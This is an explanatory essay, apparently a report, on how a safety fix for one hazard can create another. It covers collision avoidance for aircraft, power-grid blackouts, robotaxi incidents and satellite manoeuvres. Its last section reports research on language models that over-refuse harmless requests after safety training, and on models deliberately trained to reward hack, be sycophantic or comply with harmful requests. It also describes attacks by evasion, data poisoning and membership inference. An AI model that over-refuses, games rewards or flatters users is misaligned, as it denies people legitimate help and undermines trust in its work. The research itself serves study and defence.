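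Engineers wrote TCAS's rules by hand. For ACAS X, they instead specified how likely aircraft are to move in different ways, how crews might respond, and the penalty for each outcome. A computer then worked backwards from the closest point of approach, calculating the expected penalty of each advisory for very many combinations of height, vertical speed and time remaining. The onboard system stores the results in a table and looks up the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

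Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. An alert is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. The alert penalty should prevent some unnecessary alerts, each of which could disturb other traffic. The choice of penalties matters for the same reason as the choice of reward for a learning agent.

The calculation covers one intruder at a time, since a table for every combination of several aircraft would be far too large. One way to handle several is to add up the costs for each. With invented figures for two intruders, B and C:

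| Manoeuvre | Cost against B | Cost against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Descend | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

A climb is best against B alone, but the total favours a descent. Using the total catches the kind of error in the first section that would have sent EWG into AFR's path. But each cost assumes that later manoeuvres will suit that intruder. If the aircraft will soon have to climb for one and descend for the other, the total can make the situation look safer than it is. As discussed earlier, having a safe manoeuvre for each neighbour doesn't guarantee that one manoeuvre is safe for all of them.

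ACAS X also receives no data on controllers' instructions. It can allow for the chance that an intruder will move unexpectedly, but it still depends on the rule that pilots follow its advisories over those instructions.

### The case for a simple last layer

Despite these problems, replacing TCAS with a program that checks the whole sector would have serious disadvantages in the last half-minute before a possible collision.

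The main drawback of a wider check is that it depends on radar data, flight plans and a working link to the ground, and TCAS acts when something in those systems has already gone wrong. At Überlingen, TCAS alerted both crews 7 seconds before the controller started to speak, and it needed only the transponders on the two aircraft.

A more sophisticated last layer of collision avoidance could make the whole system less safe if it shared the weaknesses of the layers before it. Suppose controllers and their tools miss 1 in 1,000 serious conflicts, and the last layer fails in 12% of the cases that reach it. If the failures are independent, 0.12 conflicts per 1,000 get through both. If half of the ground failures come from bad data that the last layer also relies on, and it always fails in those cases, the number rises to 0.56 per 1,000, nearly five times as many.

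Time is also short. If a crew has 35 seconds and needs 5 to respond, every second that a program spends on a wider search or a controller spends on approval leaves less time to manoeuvre. At 1,500 feet a minute, a 10-second delay means 250 feet less climb or descent. The AWARE prototype tested nine manoeuvres in 1 or 2 seconds, so computing speed may not be the obstacle it once was. But it then gave the controller up to 30 seconds to respond, which is nearly all of the crew's 35 seconds.

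A local system is also easier to test thoroughly, because engineers can simulate a much larger share of the possible encounters between two aircraft than of the possible states of a whole sector. In the last seconds, the certain danger from one aircraft usually outweighs a possible conflict with another a minute later. In the Lincoln Laboratory simulations, aircraft were safer with TCAS than without it, even in encounters with several threats.

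This argument supports using a local system as a last resort, but not relying on one in ordinary operations. In its planning guidance, ICAO likewise tells authorities not to count on airborne collision avoidance when they decide how much air traffic control an area needs. If traffic became so dense that TCAS advisories regularly sent aircraft towards other aircraft, the better remedy would be to resolve conflicts earlier or let fewer aircraft in.

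### SMART and the planning of traffic

The FAA's newest ground tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), works at the opposite end of the timescale. It comes from Air Space Intelligence, which won an $875 million, 12-year contract in June 2026, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). SMART adds to a larger system that will help the FAA's national command centre balance the number of flights against airport and airspace capacity.

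The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer. It uses AI to predict traffic from airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints, and helps the FAA and airlines agree on routes and departure times. The fact sheet also mentions finding "potential conflicts before they occur", but this seems to mean mainly clashes between schedules and available capacity. In the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, the agency's administrator spoke of thousands of "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays.

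SMART therefore isn't a resolver in the sense used here. It recommends changes to relieve congestion, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The FAA started using it on 21 September 2026 around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. On 10 November the agency announced an expansion to all 22 en route centres. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), specialists in Washington study the system's output and forward recommendations to the command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them.

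By the time of the announcement, the FAA credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, or fewer than four a day. On average, each was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel, which saved about 30 hours of flying in total. These averages cover only the rerouted flights, and leave out any delay to other aircraft and any extra work for the controllers who received the traffic.

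Those effects could be good or bad. Suppose one sector expects 50 aircraft and can handle 45, while its neighbour expects 42 and can also handle 45. Moving five flights to the neighbour solves the first sector's problem but leaves the neighbour with 47. Routing them through two other sectors with enough room might avoid this. Since SMART combines about 200 streams of data from across the system, it should be able to find such routes, but the savings reported so far don't show how often it does.

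Spreading traffic out could also make chain reactions less likely. In the simple model from the theory section, the number of new conflicts per resolution, k, rises with density. Suppose that k is 0.6 in one sector and 0.2 in another of the same size, and that the number of original conflicts rises with the square of density. Evening out the traffic so that k is 0.4 in both would cut total conflicts by about 44%. Real sectors differ in far more than density, so this example illustrates why earlier planning might help but is not an estimate of what SMART will achieve.

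More than two dozen members of Congress asked for evidence in a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports, and complained of little openness about how SMART's recommendations might affect crowded airspace and overworked controllers. Several sources had told them that frontline safety workers received only a few days' notice of the launch, or none.

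The lawmakers asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards that SMART would have to meet before national use. Ninety days from the launch would have been around 20 December, but the FAA announced the expansion after 50 days. On 24 November, Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, reported that the announcement didn't address the questions about testing and training, and that House Democrats were again asking for details of safety testing, training and oversight.

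## The record of power grids, self-driving cars and satellites

Power grids, self-driving cars and satellites also rely on devices that respond to a nearby hazard with little information about the rest of the system. It's easy to claim that an accident involving automation resembles EWG's climb into AFR's path, so a test of that claim is useful.

A case is a close parallel if the new hazard would not have arisen had the device done nothing, and if the device read its own situation correctly. EWG's climb meets both conditions, since AFR was no threat until EWG climbed, and the prediction about EWG and EZS was accurate. The parallel is loose if the harm came from misreading the original hazard or from a fault elsewhere. The remedy is then better sensing or a repair, rather than a wider check of how the action would affect others.

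### How protection spreads a fault through a grid

Relays monitor power lines, transformers and generators, and disconnect them when current or voltage leaves a safe range. This prevents damage that could take months to repair. But other equipment then has to do what the disconnected equipment was doing for the grid.

Suppose three parallel power lines can each carry 400 megawatts (MW), and each is carrying 300. If one disconnects, the other two have to carry 450 each. Their relays then correctly disconnect them too, and none of the 900 MW can get through. If the lines had been carrying 250 each, the remaining two would have carried 375 and stayed in service. (Real power rarely divides this evenly.) Grid operators therefore try to keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single component, a rule they call N-1.

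On 14 August 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, and their relays correctly disconnected them. This pushed their load onto other lines. A relay on one of those lines then disconnected the line because its heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit, although it was only overloaded. The cascade that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

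ERGEG, a group of European energy regulators, investigated a cascade of power line disconnections that began in northern Germany on 4 November 2006. The cascade split the European grid into three areas, each with a mismatch between generation and demand.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal spread through rising voltage instead of overloaded lines. It cut power to more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report of an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade while voltage rose.

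Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb it and lightly loaded ones supply it, so voltage tends to rise when less power is flowing. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and in Spain they did this by hand.

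Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 MW would absorb 10 at 50 MW, and none after disconnecting. A fall in output therefore raised the voltage both because the plants absorbed less reactive power and because the lines carried less load.

Half an hour before the blackout, the operators were dealing with a different hazard. At 12:03, power and voltage began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds, mainly in Spain and Portugal. At 12:19, a slower swing appeared across the continent. The Spanish and French operators followed their joint protocol by connecting more lines, reducing exports from Spain, and setting a direct-current link to France to carry constant power. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, also disconnected some shunt reactors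 because voltage had dropped during the swings.

These measures stopped the swings but raised the voltage. The voltage was still within limits, and operators had begun to reconnect shunt reactors, but only about 58% of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, according to the expert panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026). Red Eléctrica had also asked for another power station in the south to help control voltage, but the station needed an hour and a half to start (Government of Spain, 2025).

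The voltages below are from the 400-kilovolt (kV) network, where the normal upper limit in Spain was 435 kV.

| Time | What happened | Voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones lost another 208 MW | Below 420 kV but rising |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW | 417.9 kV, then 424 kV |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two sites near Badajoz disconnected 727 MW | About 430 to 435 kV |
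| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected 928 MW | Above 435 kV |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Rising sharply in the south |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link disconnected and the system collapsed | Falling to zero |

The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 units of reactive power, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Each later disconnection removed more absorption and pushed the remaining plants closer to their limits. The time between major disconnections shrank from 19 seconds to about one second. In the chain model from the theory section, k seems to have passed 1, so the disconnections no longer died out.

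*Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, says that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so by that measure Spain had no high-voltage violations before the collapse.

### Whether the plants were right to disconnect

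A plant's relay measures the voltage at that plant. It has no data on how close other plants are to their limits, or how much their voltage will rise if this plant disconnects. Disconnecting removes the danger to the plant's own equipment but creates a greater one for neighbouring plants.

It is harder to establish whether each plant followed its own rule. Spain's rules required plants to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The grid could operate at up to 435 kV, while most of Europe used a limit of 420 kV. Some plants therefore had no margin between the highest voltage the grid operator could allow and the voltage at which they could disconnect.

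Many plants didn't meet even these requirements. The panel found relays with thresholds set too low, and some that acted instantly instead of waiting for a short spike to pass. The Spanish government also found that some disconnections were improper, though others were within the authorised limits.

The Granada disconnection shows how a plant can follow one rule while breaking another. Red Eléctrica calls the disconnection incorrect because the voltage where the plant joined the transmission network was below 418 kV. But the relay was on the other side of the transformer, which operates at 220 kV. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's settings, which suited the earlier low voltage, may not have adjusted quickly enough as the voltage rose. The relay may therefore have responded correctly to the voltage it measured, even though the plant broke the rule on staying connected.

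The evidence from Badajoz is less clear. Modern Power Systems' account of the panel's earlier factual report explains that a reading of 435.4 kV at one site may partly reflect the plant's own disconnection, because of how the instruments calculate and time their measurements. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives last readings of 429.9 to 434.0 kV from other instruments there.

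Red Eléctrica has a stake in how the blackout is explained. Spain's competition regulator opened only three cases in the most serious category over the blackout, and one is against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). By 3 December 2026 the regulator had calculated the first penalties, for minor infringements. It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)).

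No one can test what would have happened if the Granada plant had stayed connected. The closest thing to a direct measurement is the voltage rise from under 418 kV to 424 kV after it disconnected, although voltage was already climbing for other reasons. The panel's simulations show that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, wouldn't have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

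### Emergency measures for a different emergency

When generators disconnect, the grid's frequency falls, and automatic schemes disconnect consumers to rebalance supply and demand. In Spain, the schemes first disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps when the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, half a hertz below normal. The panel found that the schemes worked as designed, but disconnecting consumers also reduces the load on the lines, which raises voltage.

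The schemes followed their rule in response to a real fall in frequency. They could not account for the effect on voltage because their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation. Modern Power Systems reports that the Spanish government's committee concluded that load shedding may have added to the overvoltage. The shedding probably didn't decide the outcome, since the grid was already falling out of step with the rest of Europe when the schemes started.

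The direct-current link to France caused a similar problem. Its constant-power setting had helped to damp the swings, but the setting then kept the link sending 1,000 MW out of Spain while Spain and Portugal were short of power. Red Eléctrica notes that this made the shortage 1,000 MW worse after the other lines to France disconnected.

Local protection still has value. The alternating-current lines to France also disconnected, to protect the grid on the French side. This deprived Spain and Portugal of imports when they most needed them, but only a small area of France lost power, and the French and Moroccan grids could help restart Spain's. Relays that depended on a control centre's analysis of the whole peninsula would also have been too slow, because the largest losses in the cascade came within 21 seconds.

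The panel therefore recommends changing how local devices behave instead of removing them. Wind and solar plants would adjust their absorption as the voltage changes, and shunt reactors would switch automatically. Grid operators would check relay settings and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, before the same fault could contribute to a cascade. Spain would also adopt the 420 kV limit, leaving a margin of at least 15 kV below the voltage at which plants may disconnect.

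### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

A technical review that Cruise commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the taxi couldn't have predicted the collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The taxi's sensors detected the other car hitting the pedestrian, and the taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before the impact. She then dropped out of the view of its lidar, which uses laser light to locate objects.

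The relevant harm came from the car's decision about what to do after the impact. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so pulling over is often sensible. According to a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise's software chose its response partly based on the location and apparent severity of the impact. The car would pull over in many cases and stay where it was in others.

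Fortune (2024) reports that the software treated the collision as a side impact. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that Exponent identified. The software incorrectly located the woman, the point of impact on the car, and the car itself. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop instead of driving on.

The dragging meets the first condition for a close parallel, because it wouldn't have happened if the car had stayed still. It doesn't meet the second, because the software was responding to a side impact that hadn't happened. Pulling over may have been the right response to such an impact, but according to the recall document it wasn't the desired response in these circumstances, so a different response was already part of Cruise's design.

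A resolver can't assume an action is safe just because people treat it as safe by default. Pulling over is safe only if the space under and around the car is clear. Software that has lost track of a pedestrian the car has just hit can't establish that, so staying still is probably the better choice until someone can check. But a stationary car can also create danger, as a different fleet in the same city showed two years later.

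### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went out across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark signals with their hazard lights on. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune (2025)).

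Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, according to the company's account reported in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* (O'Kane, 2025). A car can also ask Waymo to confirm that its choice is safe. During the blackout, so many signals were out at once that these requests came in faster than the company could answer them, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive.

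Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 30 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 60 a minute. At 20 requests a minute, cars hardly have to wait. At 90 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait five minutes for an answer. The growth slows only when so many cars are waiting that few are left to send new requests. The city had about 1,000 Waymo cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

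Each car faced a real hazard, an intersection without signals, and its design allowed it to pause for confirmation. The car had no information about how many others were waiting for the same people, and its decision didn't account for the traffic building up behind it. This resembles the case in the theory section where separate resolvers choose the same free space, except that the cars were competing for people's attention.

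Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in groups. It suspended service on Saturday evening and resumed on Sunday. Tow truck operators said they had spent hours moving its cars. Axios warns that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stationary cars could block emergency crews.

The company's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much each problem contributed. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which may have prevented some cars from contacting anyone. Traffic would have been slow even without Waymo, because human drivers faced the same dark signals. No one seems to have published an estimate of how much of the delay the stopped cars caused.

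Waymo planned a software update to help its cars cross such intersections "more decisively". The update should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but cars would also settle more doubtful cases without a person's help. Counting only crashes at intersections would make the most hesitant car look best, so the right measure would include both the crashes that confirmation prevents and the delays and blocked emergency vehicles that it causes.

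### Satellites that move out of the way

Satellite operators face a problem much closer to air traffic control. When they predict a close pass, called a conjunction, they estimate the chance of a collision from the two predicted paths and the uncertainty in each. If the chance is too high, one satellite fires its thrusters.

The change in speed can be tiny if the operator acts early. Suppose a satellite in low orbit speeds up by 1 centimetre a second. This raises its orbit slightly and makes each lap take longer, so it falls behind its old schedule. After t seconds it is behind by roughly

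3 × 0.01 × t metres

The drift comes to about 1.3 kilometres after 12 hours and 7.8 kilometres after three days. By then the satellite may be well clear of the first object, but it keeps drifting from the path other operators have on file until it makes another correction. An object that would have missed it by several kilometres may now pass much closer.

The operator therefore has to screen the new path by comparing it with the predicted paths of all other known objects. NASA's published advice to operators is to screen planned manoeuvres before carrying them out. This is much like the resolver's check against the whole sector, but it has to cover days instead of minutes.

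SpaceX (2026) reported to the US communications regulator that its Starlink internet satellites made 207,152 of these manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026. First-generation satellites averaged about 36 a year each and second-generation ones about 46, or roughly one every eight to ten days.

The total was 39% higher than the 148,696 in the previous six months, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* on Space.com. SpaceX has kept adding satellites, other operators have launched more, and the number also depends on how cautious SpaceX is, so the increase should not be taken as a sign of chain reactions. When Starlink reported 144,404 manoeuvres for the six months to May 2025, de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had lowered its threshold for moving satellites,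 which made the trend hard to interpret.

SpaceX now moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while it gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000. The lower threshold leaves less room for side effects. A manoeuvre at SpaceX's threshold can remove a risk of only 3 in 10 million, so if the new path carried a 1 in a million chance of hitting something else, the manoeuvre would more than triple the risk. At the industry threshold, the same side effect would cancel only 1% of the benefit. Induced risk in TCAS involves the same trade-off, and a very cautious operator therefore needs especially good screening.

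The filing doesn't include the number of manoeuvres that led to another close pass, or the number of planned manoeuvres that SpaceX discarded after screening. Either number would help to compare satellites with the resolvers in the traffic simulations.

### When two satellites move at once

Screening works only if the other paths stay as predicted. Suppose satellite A is due to pass 50 metres above satellite B, and each operator's program responds by raising its own satellite 500 metres. The two manoeuvres would cancel out, as they did at Überlingen, and the satellites would still pass 50 metres apart. They would have been 550 metres apart if only A had moved, or 450 if only B had. Each program would have found its new path clear because it checked that path against the other satellite's old one.

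SpaceX describes a way to avoid this by dividing responsibility by time. When another operator's satellite is passing through the orbits that Starlink uses, that operator is responsible for moving well before a close pass, and SpaceX takes over nearer the time. If the handover were 12 hours before the pass, for example, the other operator could move and publish its new path before then. SpaceX would move its own satellite only if the risk was still too high. SpaceX can also act as a backup if the other operator's thrusters fail, and the two companies don't need to discuss every pass.

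SpaceX says that, outside these agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months. In practice, Starlink nearly always gives way. This simple rule is probably fairly safe while only one very large fleet follows it. If two large fleets each assumed that they should move, they would need an agreement or a fixed tie-break like the one in TCAS.

Missing data is the more immediate problem. SpaceX complains that many operators don't publish their satellites' planned paths, and that some make late manoeuvres that no one has screened. Some published paths are physically implausible, and others give far too small a margin of error. The US military squadron that does much of the screening runs its checks every eight hours, so an operator may move a satellite at short notice before the next check. New satellites can take between a day and several weeks after launch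 to enter the catalogue, and routine screening can't include them until then.

SpaceX has an interest in making this case because it wants regulators to hold its competitors to the same reporting duties it has. But any operator faces the problem it describes. A satellite can follow its rule, pass every check and still move into the path of an object that was missing from the data or had just moved.

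### Sorting the cases

The table applies the two conditions from the start of the section.

| Action | Did it create a new hazard? | Was the reading of the original hazard correct? | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish plants disconnected because of high voltage | Yes, higher voltage for other plants | At some plants, but others left too early | Close for the plants that followed the rules |
| Grid operators damped the swings | Yes, higher voltage, though within limits | Yes | Close, but only one of several causes |
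| Automatic schemes disconnected consumers | Probably, by adding to the high voltage | Yes | Close, but probably too late to change the outcome |
| Cruise's car pulled over | Yes, it dragged the pedestrian | No | Loose |
| Waymo's cars waited for confirmation | Yes, they blocked other traffic | Yes, as far as is known | Close, but no one has measured the effect |
| A satellite avoids a close pass | It can, if screening misses an object | Usually | Close in principle, with no published rate |

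The 2003 blackout includes both a close parallel and a loose one. The close parallel is that disconnecting the lines that had touched trees overloaded other lines. The relay that mistook an overload for a short circuit is a loose parallel.

Cruise is the hardest case to place. If its software had classified the collision correctly, its existing rules would have kept the car still. Correct information might not have fixed the EWG case, because a resolver can be completely right about EWG and EZS and still choose the climb. One could still argue that the two cases belong together, since in both a vehicle would have moved into a space without allowing for who was there.

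## Machine-learning models: when a fix for one failure worsens another

An aircraft that climbs can get in another's way because both use the same airspace. Similarly, the different behaviours of a machine-learning model depend on the same parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes parameters that also affect how it does arithmetic, follows instructions and answers harmless questions. Developers who measure only its response to harmful requests won't see how its other behaviours changed.

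### How a fix spreads

Suppose a model has just two parameters. Raising the first by one unit would raise failure X by 3 points and lower failure Y by 2. Raising the second by one unit would raise both failures by 1 point. To reduce X, training moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on X, in the opposite direction. A small step might lower the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. The results are:

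change in X = 3 × (−0.3) + 1 × (−0.1) = −1.0 points

change in Y = −2 × (−0.3) + 1 × (−0.1) = +0.5 points

Y gets worse although nothing in the training referred to it. With other numbers, Y could have improved or stayed the same. The calculation holds only for small steps, and real training takes many steps.

Side effects can also add up. In this invented example, fix A aims to reduce compliance with harmful requests, and fix B aims to reduce agreement with users' mistakes:

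| Model | Complies with harmful requests | Agrees with users' mistakes | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 40% | 4% |
| Fix A only | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| Fix B only | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| Both fixes | 10% | 15% | 12% |

Each fix passes its own test, but together they triple the refusals of harmless requests. Testing each fix separately for these refusals might not reveal the problem. If the developers allowed an increase of up to 5 points, each fix would pass on its own but the two together would exceed the limit, so someone has to test the model with both fixes in place.

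### Shortcuts in image models

Some of the clearest experiments come from image recognition. A shortcut is a clue that predicts the right answer in the training images but not elsewhere. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a set of images with two shortcuts. The model has to classify the car in each image as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

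They then tested models on images where one or both clues pointed the wrong way. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with ordinary images. The models in the middle three rows were trained with a method that concentrates on the groups of images where the model does worst, using labels for one or both clues.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Loss: wrong background | Loss: wrong object | Loss: both wrong |
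|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the loss from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the loss from a misleading background. Both results are close parallels by the previous section's test, because the standard model relied less on the other clue than the corrected models did, and the labels correctly identified the targeted shortcut.

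The last column is more encouraging, because each single fix helped when both clues were wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how this can happen, using a simplified model where each clue adds to or subtracts from a total and the answer is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car itself counts for 2, the background for 3 and the object for 1.5.

| Image | No fix | Object removed as a clue | Background removed as a clue |
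|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong background | 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Wrong object | 2 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Both wrong | 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

With no fix, images with the wrong background succeed only because the object happens to offset it. Removing the object makes them fail, even though the worst total improves from −2.5 to −1. Removing the background instead makes every total positive, so a partial fix can be enough if it removes the strongest shortcuts.

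Alavi proved that in this model the worst group's accuracy never falls as fixes cover more shortcuts, though individual groups can get worse. In simulations, 98.4% of the predicted declines occurred, but this fell to 35% when only half of the training examples included the fix. The effect therefore depends on how thoroughly developers apply the fix.

The method also needs a reliable check that each edited image still matches its label. In one simulation with otherwise perfect data, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst-performing group to zero.

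Li and colleagues found similar trade-offs on ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, but the evidence there is weaker. After a model was trained to rely less on texture, a watermark changed its accuracy in recognizing cardboard boxes by 36 percentage points, up from 30. ImageNet's standard test has only 50 images of each kind of object, so that increase amounts to three images.

Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each shortcut and weights the layers according to the image. It reduced the model's reliance on every shortcut they measured in both collections. It doesn't need labels on each image, but designers have to know which shortcuts to correct for. *MiMu* (2025) presents another method for handling several shortcuts. That method also performed well, but the paper describes how the shortcuts affect each other as still unknown.

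### Defences that raise other risks

A fix can also make a model easier to attack in a different way. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed studies of how defences against one risk affect others. Three of the risks are attacks. In evasion, an attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. In poisoning, an attacker plants bad examples in the training data. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in that data.

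| Defence | Meant to reduce | Can increase | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered inputs | Evasion | Membership inference | The model memorises some training records more strongly |
| Removing unusual records | Poisoning | Membership inference | After retraining, the model memorises other records instead |
| Adding noise during training (differential privacy) | Membership inference | Unequal accuracy between groups | The noise does more harm to groups with few records |
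| Equalising results between groups | Discrimination | Membership inference | The model memorises some records from smaller groups |

The second row resembles a chain reaction, because removing the most exposed records leaves others more exposed. Some side effects are helpful, though. Removing unusual records makes evasion harder, and differential privacy makes it harder to reconstruct the training data.

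Duddu and colleagues suggest predicting side effects by looking for factors shared by a defence and a risk. For example, training on altered inputs makes training records easier to tell from other records. Membership inference depends on that difference, so the risk of it should rise. But the same defence also moves most records further from the boundary between categories, which should lower that risk. An expert has to judge which factor matters more, and then test the prediction. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for such tests, notes that a comprehensive evaluation is still missing.

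### Safety training and harmless requests

Developers often teach language models to refuse harmful requests by training them on examples of such requests followed by refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that this raised the success rate against harmful requests above 90% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But the refusal rate for requests that only seemed harmful, such as asking how to kill a computer process, rose above 20%.

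The paper's explanation resembles the two-parameter example. Training a model to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. A harmless question about how to kill a computer process may be similar enough to a violent request that the model learns to refuse both.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the harmful part from harmful training requests and tested whether models still refused what remained. One such request asked how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet legally. Models often refused these harmless requests, but less often as the wording moved further from the original. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the statement of refusal in training replies from the reasons for it, and found that the statement itself also contributed significantly to false refusals.

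A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both harmful compliance and excessive refusal.

Reducing one failure may also do little to reduce a related one. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (2026), one intervention cut sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) by 62% compared with ordinary training, but refusals of harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. In a smaller model, refusals fell.

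### One treatment with opposite effects

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. For example, a model might be given a maths question on its own and then with a user's wrong answer attached, and learn to treat both alike. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven versions of the method on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The table shows the change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for two of these versions, with 20 runs for each result.

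| Failure | Matching internal activity | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow bad example | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading clues | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Each model had only one of these induced failures, so the table shows that the same treatment can help one model and harm another, not that a single model became more sycophantic as it stopped reward hacking. The increases in reliance on misleading clues and in sycophancy under answer matching varied too much across runs to be statistically significant.

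A separate test looked for a side effect more directly, by comparing the same models before and after consistency training. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after the training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Further training of any kind may account for some of this increase, since the models were compared only with their earlier versions.

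The side effects of consistency training seem to depend heavily on the starting model. The training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points across Llama models that hadn't been through standard instruction training, but the average change was close to zero in the versions that had. Africa and Mani explain that an already sycophantic model produces sycophantic answers, which it then learns to copy. Side effects measured in one model may therefore be a poor predictor of those in another.

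### Ten failures and automated researchers

Safety research is becoming automated, which makes it easier to produce many narrow fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and privacy violations. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, training open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

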